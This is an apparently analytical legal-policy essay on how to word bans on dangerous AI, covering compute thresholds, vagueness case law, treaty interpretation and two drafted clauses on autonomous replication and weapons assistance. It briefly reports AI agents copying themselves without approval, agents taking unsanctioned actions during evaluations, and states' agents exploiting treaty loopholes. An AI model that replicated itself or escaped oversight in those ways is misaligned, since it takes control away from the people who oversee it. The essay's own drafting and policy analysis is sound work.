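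France and Germany wanted to raise the compute threshold, although the drift calculation suggests lowering it. Which is right depends on the threshold's purpose. The AI Act's threshold is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones, so it has to rise as those models use more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. A threshold meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability has to fall, because producing that ability takes less compute over time.

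The FRONTIER Act confuses these purposes. It requires the official to set the threshold to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances can make smaller models dangerous, but the official may only raise the threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations presented such a risk, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it. The bill is more flexible about tests. The outside assessors it would license must explain how their methods will keep up with the technology, and lose their licence if those methods become obsolete.

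The MIRI draft allows the fastest response, but its executive council initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus. Either country could let an emergency reduction lapse after 30 days by withholding approval, which would restore the old, higher limit. A drafter could prevent disagreement from leaving an outdated limit in place by making the limit fall by two-thirds every year unless the council agreed to keep it unchanged.

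An automatic reduction in the compute limit would need a rule for existing models and for training runs already under way. The FRONTIER Act applies any change only to later obligations, and only after at least 180 days. The MIRI draft lets people keep using models that predate the agreement but limits how much further they may be trained. A criminal law would need similar protection, so that a developer does not become an offender because officials lowered the limit after training had finished.

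## How courts and treaty parties read imprecise prohibitions

Even a law based on numbers usually contains some words of degree, such as "substantially" or "meaningful". How many of these words a ban can contain and still work depends on who applies it. An American court can strike down a criminal statute for vagueness and free the defendant. When governments disagree about a vague word in a treaty, the treaty stays in force, and often no court has the power to settle the dispute.

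### The American tests for vagueness

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a criminal law violates the Constitution's guarantee of due process if it does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or if it has so few standards that it "invites arbitrary enforcement". The notice requirement protects an engineer who has to decide whether to start a training run, and the requirement for standards protects a company from a prosecutor who charges it but ignores a competitor with an equally capable model.

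Samuel Johnson, a convicted felon, pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm. He received 15 years, when the maximum would otherwise have been 10, because the trial court counted three of his earlier crimes as violent felonies, including possession of a short-barrelled shotgun. The statute defined violent felonies to include burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury.

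Precedent required the judges to imagine the ordinary case of that crime, rather than consider how Johnson had committed it, and then decide whether the ordinary case was risky enough. Six of the nine justices found this unconstitutional. In an earlier decision on attempted burglary, the majority had pictured a homeowner giving chase and a violent encounter, while the dissent had pictured the homeowner shouting "Who's there?" and the burglar running away. The statute gave no way to choose between these accounts and did not specify how much risk was "serious". The Court thought either uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but not both together.

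The government replied that some crimes are obviously dangerous. The Court answered by citing an old law that barred grocers from charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate". It had struck down that law even though charging $1,000 for a pound of sugar would clearly be unjust. Supporters of an AI ban therefore cannot save a vague definition by describing a system that everyone would agree is superintelligent.

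The ruling still leaves room for words of degree, because the Court did not generally doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. In 2018 the Court struck down a similar definition in a deportation case because it combined "an ordinary-case requirement and an ill-defined risk threshold". Rory Little, writing on SCOTUSblog, asked whether the real problem in Johnson's case was the rule that judges must assess crimes in the abstract. If so, the Johnson decision is less of a threat to an AI ban, which would normally concern a particular model that experts can test.

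### A ban with a 20-year sentence

The Sanders–Casar bill would punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti. In their summary, Sanders and Casar compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and say companies would face a "corporate death penalty." A court would read the bill's definitions closely before imposing such sentences.

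The reasoning in Johnson's case applies most strongly to the test of whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity, because the answer depends partly on how the rest of the world would respond. Two judges could imagine that response as differently as the justices imagined the burglary. The test of whether a system outperforms people in most domains is also imprecise, but a court could at least apply it to measured results.

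Press accounts differed on whether the bill also bans systems that show early signs of superintelligence, but Reason reports that the text forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

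"Greatly" is a matter of degree, which a court could judge from evidence. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. Lawyers could argue about whether doubling is enough. "Could lead to" is harder to defend. If the six characteristics are only examples, a prosecutor could propose a seventh, such as long-term memory, and a judge would have to guess how it might lead to superintelligence. If the list is complete, Congress could delete "could lead to" without changing the definition.

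The justices also wondered whether the danger of possessing a shotgun includes the crimes its owner might commit later. Justice Thomas, who wanted to decide the case on narrower grounds, wrote that possession is a threat only when the owner chooses to do something more. The same is often true of a model on a company's server. A legislature can still ban possession. American law restricts shotguns with barrels shorter than 18 inches, so nobody has to estimate the risk of a particular gun.

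Courts tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate business. In a 1982 case about shops selling drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court said that companies can be expected to consult the law before acting, and may be able to ask an agency what it means. The Court also tolerates more vagueness when the penalties are civil. A definition that is too vague to support a 20-year prison sentence might therefore be precise enough to justify refusing a licence.

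### Foreseeability in Europe

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states from convicting people for acts that were not crimes when they were committed. The European Court of Human Rights interprets this to mean that the law must be accessible and its application foreseeable, if necessary with legal advice.

In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager challenged his conviction for selling products, including vitamin C, that only pharmacists could sell. He argued that the legal definition of a medicinal product was too vague, and French trial courts had disagreed about similar products. He lost, partly because France's highest court had ruled consistently and partly because people who trade professionally must take particular care to assess the risks of their trade.

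An AI company with a large legal department could expect even less sympathy. But the first company charged under a new AI ban would have no earlier judgments to guide it, unlike the supermarket manager. Official guidance can help fill that gap, as the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices try to do. A state cannot always avoid Article 7 by calling a penalty administrative, because the court considers the penalty's severity and purpose.

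### What the accused has to know

A loose definition is fairer if the prosecutor must prove that the accused knew the facts that made the conduct illegal. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant owned a rifle that somebody had altered so it could fire automatically. He said it had never done so while he had it. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew about the features that made the rifle a machine gun.

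A knowledge requirement works well for the rifle because the rifle's features determine what it is. A developer, however, may know every test result for its model and still not know whether the model outperforms people in "most" domains. The requirement protects people who are unaware of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't help those who know about the ability determine whether it is prohibited.

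Prohibitions also cause problems when a developer discovers an ability after training. Suppose a company finishes a model in March and learns from its own tests in May that the model can do something the law forbids. The company did not knowingly develop a prohibited system, but from May it knowingly possesses one, which is an offense if the law bans knowing possession without exceptions.

Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 gives someone accused of possessing a chemical weapon a defence if they did not know or suspect what the object was and had no reason to. They also have a defence if they found out and, as soon as reasonably practicable, took all reasonable steps to tell the authorities. An AI law could adapt this by giving a developer who discovers a prohibited capability a few days to report it, restrict access to the model and follow the regulator's instructions.

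Reason criticises the Sanders–Casar bill because its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. That standard is sensible for a company that knew its previous model had nearly reached the limit and decided not to test the next one. It is much harsher if engineers must estimate the risk that some characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence, so the objection is really to combining a recklessness standard with such imprecise wording.

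A still looser mental element requires only that the accused should have foreseen the ability. A law can also impose strict liability, which requires no fault. The forum post *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* calls this essential for AGI (artificial general intelligence), and points out that product liability and export controls already work this way. Strict liability would remove the advantage of not looking for the ability. It is reasonable for fines and withdrawing a licence, but a judge considering a long prison sentence would probably share the Supreme Court's reluctance to convict a man who thought he owned an ordinary rifle.

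### How governments interpret a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the usual rules for interpreting treaties. Article 31 requires parties to interpret a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context and in light of its object and purpose. They must also take account of later agreements about its meaning and of practice that establishes such an agreement, which gives some weight to decisions like the 2021 one on aerosolised chemicals. Under Article 32, they may use the negotiating record to confirm a meaning, or to find one if the text is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd result.

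These rules can lead to a different answer from a criminal court's. Suppose a treaty bans AI agents that "copy themselves", and a government runs an agent that spreads by distilling itself into smaller successors. Even if the successors are not copies in the ordinary sense, the purpose of the ban would support including them. An American court would have to read a criminal statute in the defendant's favour if it was still in doubt after trying every other method of interpretation.

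The weakness of the treaty rules is that each government usually applies them to itself. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that states, or AI agents acting for them, might exploit loopholes in agreements on advanced AI. It discusses giving such treaties special rules of interpretation and their own dispute-settlement bodies. For example, a treaty could bar developers from relying on a technical difference between a copy and a successor that does the same work.

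### Two nuclear treaties that define nothing

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to manufacture or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", but defines neither term. It does define a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded such a device before 1967. William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that a comprehensive definition of "manufacture" had not been possible either. He thought the word covered building a prototype and making components relevant only to a nuclear explosive.

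By leaving "nuclear weapon" undefined, the negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided having to describe how a bomb works or amend the text for each new design. They also avoided an argument that a definition had caused in Latin America. The region's 1967 treaty defines a nuclear weapon partly by its suitability "for warlike purposes", and Argentina and Brazil held that they could carry out nuclear explosions for peaceful ends such as excavation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty ruled out that exception by also covering "other nuclear explosive devices".

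The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not specify how far a country may go before it has started to manufacture a weapon. International inspectors concluded in 2015 that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, but nobody had found an assembled bomb. The United States accused Iran of violating the ban on manufacture, and Iran insisted that its programme was peaceful.

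The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" without defining a nuclear explosion. Some nuclear powers had wanted to exempt very small explosions, but a numerical limit would have started an argument about its size. The negotiators left out both a limit and a list of permitted experiments, which let them agree on a total ban without publishing sensitive details of weapons research. The United States understands the ban to allow "subcritical" experiments, in which no self-sustaining chain reaction occurs.

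The remaining dispute concerns explosions too small for the monitoring network to detect reliably. Since 2019, American officials have accused Russia of conducting tests that produced some nuclear yield, which Russia denies. The treaty has never entered into force, so its inspectors cannot visit the site. Even with access, a definition would help only if they could measure the yield.

Leaving "nuclear weapon" undefined worked as well as it did because everyone already agreed on the clear cases. No government disputes that the device dropped on Nagasaki was a nuclear weapon. But nobody can point to an example of superintelligence, and researchers looking at similar models have disagreed about whether they count as self-replicating. A treaty that left these terms undefined would give its parties very few agreed cases to start from.

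### When is precision worth its cost?

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats precision as a matter of cost. Rules are usually more expensive to create, because somebody must work out the right content in advance. Standards are more expensive to use, because everyone who plans an action, and every judge who reviews one, must work out the content again. Rules therefore pay off when the same question arises often. In symbols, a rule is the cheaper choice if:

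n × s > F

F is the extra cost of writing the rule, s is the saving each time someone applies it, and n is the number of times people apply it before it needs replacing. If F is $20 million and s is $100,000, the rule pays for itself after 200 applications, which a speed limit reaches in minutes.

The number n includes every occasion on which a company checks whether it may train or release a model, so a rule may be worthwhile even though catastrophes caused by AI would be rare. Ten developers that each made 20 such decisions a year would make 200 in total. If the technology made the rule obsolete after six months, however, they would make only 100, and the rule would cost more than it saved. The cases also have to be alike, and a rule that suits chatbots may not suit tools for designing proteins.

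The case for rules over standards is stronger when a mistake could be catastrophic, because a court would rule on a standard too late to prevent the harm. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule if they can find out more easily what it requires. The lawyer's post on AGI bans likewise argues for crisp thresholds, on the grounds that courts can tolerate ambiguity in ordinary crimes only because their errors do not end civilisation. This is a good reason to settle the law's content before a company trains a model, but it does not show that the legislature should use a single number, particularly when any number goes out of date.

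Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A regulator can apply a broad standard to one company's plans in advance and issue a decision that binds that company like a rule. This costs more per case, but there are so few frontier developers that the total cost might be acceptable.

### From treaty to criminal law

A treaty member normally needs its own legislation before it can punish a company or an engineer. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to pass penal laws, and Congress did so by copying the treaty's definition almost word for word. Prosecutors later used the statute against Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania who had spread irritating chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb, and Bond faced six years in prison.

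In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Bond, who had been prosecuted under a chemical weapons law for a local assault. The majority would not assume that Congress had meant to make ordinary local assaults chemical weapons offences, and noted that the government's reading would cover a parent who thought of poisoning a goldfish with vinegar. Three justices thought that the law's words plainly covered Bond, but found it unconstitutional as applied to her. The broad definition had caused few problems among governments, which had no interest in local crimes such as putting chemicals on a doorknob.

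A legislature implementing an AI treaty would need to adapt the treaty's wording more than Congress did. Where the treaty requires a state to prevent the development of uncontrollable systems, the statute should define an offence that a person can commit, such as unauthorised training above a compute limit, and specify its mental element and defences. Britain's 1998 act on the test ban treaty made a small change of this kind. It copies the words "any other nuclear explosion" but adds a mental element, so it applies only to a person who "knowingly causes" one.

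When countries translate the treaty's prohibition into national law, they will choose different acts and thresholds, and a company could move to the most lenient country. The treaty could prevent some of this by requiring every member to enact a minimum offence, while keeping its own prohibition broader. A government that helped a developer avoid the wording of the offence would then still be in breach of the treaty, although the developer's engineers could not be imprisoned for it.

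## Two example clauses, drafted and tested

The two clauses below, one on autonomous replication and one on help with weapons, show how a drafter might turn a one-sentence ban into something a regulator could apply. They are illustrations, and no government, campaign or company has proposed them. Each step adds one drafting device, which removes an error but creates a new one.

### A clause on autonomous replication

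The starting sentence is a shortened form of the scientists' line from Beijing: "No AI system may copy itself without human approval."

If this means approval of each copy, the sentence covers the shop's agent that starts extra instances when the website gets busy. Some researchers also count such scaling as replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines self-replication as an agent deploying "a complete, functional replica of itself" on other machines without human supervision. Its experiment measures how often an agent in control of a server cluster copies itself when the system is overloaded. The definition is reasonable for measuring a risk, but in a ban it would outlaw ordinary scaling.

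1. Object. The ban now applies to any person or public body that knowingly operates or releases such an agent. A "copy" must be a running system that uses the agent's weights, or weights derived from them, and can itself replicate. This gives a court somebody to punish and leaves out nightly backups. However, an agent could now lawfully send out copies that lack the tools to replicate, and somebody could add those tools later.

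2. Authorisation. The clause replaces "human approval" with advance permission from whoever lawfully controls the machines, for a stated number of copies. The shop's agent is now lawful within its limit. Criminals who spread a stolen model to strangers' machines are in breach, whereas the starting sentence would have accepted their own approval. But a company with large data centres could authorise a million copies on its own machines. The approval might also be a formality, and participants in the London meeting told The Future Society, in discussing military AI, that this would always be hard to verify.

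3. Exclusion. A safety team that wants to know whether an agent will exceed its limit has to set a limit and let the agent break it. The clause therefore exempts tests on isolated machines if the team notifies the regulator first. The new difficulty is that isolation can fail. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs. The exemption therefore ends once a copy runs outside the test machines, even if a contractor left them connected by mistake.

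4. Presumption. An operator could claim to have had no idea that the agent would spread. If copies appear on machines without permission, the regulator therefore presumes that the operator knew, unless the operator shows that it took reasonable precautions. A hobbyist who downloaded an altered model and kept no records might be unable to show this. The presumption applies only to fines and licences, not to criminal charges.

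5. Annex. An annex caps the number of copies that anyone may authorise without a licence, which deals with the company and its million copies. It also sets the standard of isolation for tests. The regulator can tighten the annex immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the legislature confirms it, and only the legislature can loosen it. A cap that is too low could therefore hold up legitimate services for months.

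The clause now reads:

> (1) No person or public body may knowingly operate or release an AI agent that sets up running copies of itself on any machine without prior written permission from the person in lawful control of that machine, or in greater numbers than that person has permitted.
>
> (2) A copy is any running system that uses the agent's weights, or weights derived from them, and can set up further copies.
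>
> (3) Paragraph 1 does not apply to a test on isolated machines if the tester has notified the regulator and no copy runs outside those machines.
>
> (4) In proceedings about a fine or licence, if copies run without permission, the regulator must presume that the operator knew the agent would set them up, unless the operator shows that it took reasonable precautions.
>
> (5) The annex sets the standard of isolation for tests and the number of copies that a person may permit without a licence.

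### A clause on help with weapons

The experts in London also discussed a ban on AI responses containing information or instructions "that can assist malicious actors" in developing weapons of mass destruction. A one-sentence version would read, "No AI system may produce information that can help malicious actors develop weapons of mass destruction."

Most chemistry lessons would break this rule, because a malicious person could learn something from them. A government would also deny that its own scientists are malicious.

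1. Object. The ban now applies to any person or public body that knowingly possesses or supplies a system able to give substantial help with creating, obtaining or using such a weapon. Nobody has to judge the motives of the person asking. The word "obtaining" also covers help with stealing a finished weapon. But the ban now probably covers many leading general models, including those that reliably refuse dangerous requests.

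2. Baseline. Help is substantial only if it materially improves a person's chance of success compared with using the internet without generative AI. The comparison assumes whatever training the system's users ordinarily have. A chemistry tutor that repeats a textbook adds nothing to this baseline. For a vaccine-design tool, the ordinary user is a biologist, so the test includes help that only a biologist could use. The clause now misses a general chatbot that gives dangerous help only to the rare specialist who uses it.

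3. Exclusion. Holders are exempt if they declare the system within 14 days of discovering the ability, protect its weights, and either block the dangerous help or give it only to checked users who need it for medicine or protection. Vaccine tools and well-guarded chatbots can then stay in use. So can a chatbot whose safeguards have a weakness that nobody has found yet. Nobody could lawfully publish the weights of a covered model.

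4. Presumption. Proving substantial help could take a trial with hundreds of volunteers. The regulator therefore presumes it when a system scores above a set limit on written tests, and the holder can try to prove otherwise. This lets the regulator act much sooner. But a good chemistry tutor should do well on a chemistry test, so the presumption brings back a false alarm that the baseline had removed.

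5. Annex. An annex contains the tests, the score limit and the security standards, and the regulator can change it in the same way as the annex on replication. This keeps outdated tests from deciding what is legal. But a change could make a lawful system illegal overnight, so holders get 90 days to comply, during which a dangerous system may remain in use.

The clause now reads:

> (1) No person or public body may knowingly possess or supply an AI system that can substantially help someone create, obtain or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
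>
> (2) Help is substantial if it makes a person with the training that the system's users ordinarily have materially more likely to succeed than the same person using the internet without generative AI.
>
> (3) Paragraph 1 does not apply to a holder that declares the system to the regulator within 14 days of discovering the ability, protects its weights as the annex requires, and either blocks such help or limits it to checked users who need it for medicine or protection.
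>
> (4) In proceedings about a fine or licence, the regulator shall presume that a system scoring above the limit in the annex can give substantial help, unless the holder proves otherwise.
>
> (5) The annex sets the tests, the limit, and the standards for security and safeguards. Holders have 90 days to comply with any change.

Like any ban on a capability, the clause would also need a separate duty to test.

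### Seven test cases

In the table, "caught" means that the wording covers the system or somebody's conduct. Neither starting sentence identifies anyone to prosecute, even where it catches the right case.

| Case | Replication, first version | Replication, last version | Weapons, first version | Weapons, last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's cloud agent starts ten extra instances, within the shop's limit | Caught, wrongly | Not caught, rightly | Not caught, rightly | Not caught, rightly |
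| A safety team tests, in a sealed environment, whether an agent will copy itself without permission | Caught, wrongly | Not caught, rightly | Not caught, rightly | Not caught, rightly |
| Criminals tell a stolen model to spread to strangers' machines and get its help with a chemical weapon | Not caught, wrongly | Caught, rightly | Caught, rightly | Caught, rightly |
| A stranger alters and republishes an open model, which then helps with weapons and spreads without anyone's instruction | Caught, rightly | Caught, rightly | Caught, rightly | Caught, rightly |
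| A vaccine-design assistant helps checked scientists study a dangerous virus | Not caught, rightly | Not caught, rightly | Caught, wrongly | Not caught, rightly |
| A chemistry tutor repeats textbook facts about poisons and scores well on written tests | Not caught, rightly | Not caught, rightly | Caught, wrongly | Caught, wrongly, unless the company rebuts the presumption |
| A state defence laboratory secretly builds an agent to spread through foreign networks and a model to design weapons, with a minister's approval | Not caught, wrongly | Caught, rightly | Not caught, wrongly | Caught, rightly |

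The first replication clause gets four of the seven cases wrong, and the last gets none. For weapons, errors fall from three to one. These results overstate how well the final versions work, because the steps were written with these cases in mind.

Small changes to the facts produce new errors. If the shop permits fifty instances and its agent starts a fifty-first on the shop's own account, the replication clause covers a harmless event. If the criminals rent their machines lawfully and permit the copying themselves, the clause misses them, although they have still committed theft. The tutor's maker could avoid the presumption's effects by declaring the tutor and adding filters, but a small company might not know it needed to.

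The entries for the altered open model concern the stranger who altered it. The replication clause does not cover the company that first published the model, because the original model did not spread by itself. The weapons clause covers that company only if the original model could already give substantial help and the company knew that it could.

### How published drafts compare

The published treaty drafts mostly try to prevent dangerous abilities by limiting training, so they have no close equivalent to either clause. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would prohibit the development, possession and use of systems trained with more than 10^24 operations, and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. Training compute would therefore decide most of the cases in the table. A shop's agent or a chemistry tutor built on one of today's leading models would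 be illegal, while a small model altered for weapons work could fall below both limits.

Miotti's draft also bans "highly dangerous" systems of any size, which might cover that small model, but its definition refers only to severe global or national security risks and gives no test for them. A more basic fault is that the draft defines a floating-point operation as a 32-bit one, while developers now do most of their training with 16 bits or fewer. Under a literal reading, most of a modern training run would not count towards the limit.

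*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the full text of the treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids that mistake by converting operations to a common standard. Its notes acknowledge that its definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. That breadth matters less than it would in the example clauses because the treaty's limits on training and chips exclude such programs anyway.

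The treaty is stricter about research than the replication clause, which requires only notice to a regulator. If a safety evaluation or medical technology needed a training run above the treaty's limits, *Article IV* would require a two-thirds vote of the executive council, and the head of the technical body would have to consider the run safe. A council vote is safer if a single mistake could be catastrophic, but it is impractical for tests that a laboratory runs every week.

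The MIRI draft also addresses groups that neither clause can reach because they work in countries that have not joined the treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories do not themselves have to enforce the ban against outsiders, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it.

Miotti drew partly on another 2023 proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). CeSIA, one of the organisations behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines, has suggested that drafters could adapt the TAISC and MIRI texts. The campaign's organisers have so far been more specific about institutions than about wording. In September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect issued the *Statement on RSI 2026*, on recursive self-improvement. It urges governments to build on the companies' own limits to establish "a common, independently verified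 threshold", but contains no model clause.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes levels of control instead of a single prohibition. Developers of higher-risk AI would need licences, only an international laboratory could build very high-risk AI, and nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk until sufficient safety measures existed. A drafter could put the example clauses into such a scheme, but would still have to define each level.

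*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) reports the closest match to the replication clause, one of 627 clauses written by AI agents. The clause lets an agent use at most 2% of its computing allowance per day on replication, and anything beyond routine maintenance needs approval from at least 70% of the agents designated as "resource-stewards". Like the example, it combines a quota with prior approval, but the approval comes from other AI agents.

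Its quota also applies to each agent separately. If the quota allowed each agent to make one copy a day, a single agent could become 2^10 = 1,024 agents after ten days. The human-written example avoids this by limiting the total number of copies that one person may permit.

### Choices that drafting cannot settle

A legislature has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid a miss. Suppose p is the probability that a system has a prohibited ability, F is the cost of stopping a harmless system, and M is the cost of allowing a dangerous one. Stopping the system has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and allowing it has an expected cost of p × M. Stopping it is therefore cheaper if:

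p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should stop any system with more than a 10% chance of having the ability. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the figure is 1%, and most of the systems it stops near that limit will lack the ability. Nobody can look up the value of M for a weapon that might kill thousands of people, so the annex's score limit is partly a political judgement.

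The same judgement determines how to treat companies that publish open models. Adding "or that somebody could easily modify to do so" to the replication clause would extend it to the original publisher of the altered model, but probably also to the publishers of most other strong open models.

Governments also have to decide whether to bind themselves. The example clauses apply to public bodies, as does Miotti's ban on "civilian or military" development. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe (2022) included an article on prohibited AI practices in an early draft of its AI convention. Under the final 2024 text, governments instead assess whether they need to ban certain uses, and the convention does not cover national defence.

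Such an exemption would reverse both of the defence laboratory's results in the table, even though a state laboratory may have more money and expertise than any criminal. But the weapons clause as written would forbid the United States to use AI to maintain its nuclear arsenal, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows it to keep. No nuclear-armed state is likely to accept that. A drafter could exempt declared nuclear weapons work and keep the ban on chemical and biological weapons, which most governments have already renounced. States would be harder to persuade on the replication clause, because their intelligence agencies may want AI agents that spread through an enemy's network and would not want to declare them.

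The last choice is who may change the rules. Under Miotti's draft, an international agency would adjust the thresholds and could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency would also research such systems, so it would be judging the safety of its own work.

*If Anyone Builds It* gives the final decision on urgent changes to a council of 15 countries. The council seeks consensus for 24 hours, then decides by a majority of those voting. With a bare quorum of ten, all voting, six votes would be enough. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, so no single country could block an urgent reduction in the compute limit. But the other members could outvote the United States and China together, which gives both powers a reason not to join.

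*Article VIII* of If Anyone Builds It goes further by letting officials change the definition of restricted research as well as interpret it. This would help them respond to a new training method within days. But if a national criminal law gave them the same power, the officials who accuse a researcher could also have written the offence.

The example clauses give the regulator 30 days and leave the lasting decision to the legislature. This protects developers from a regulator that overreaches, but a legislature that is in recess, or under pressure from local companies, could let a necessary restriction lapse. Both clauses also assume a regulator with the power to act on its findings. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every AI evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked that power, so most of those governments would have to create or strengthen a regulator before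 they could use either clause.
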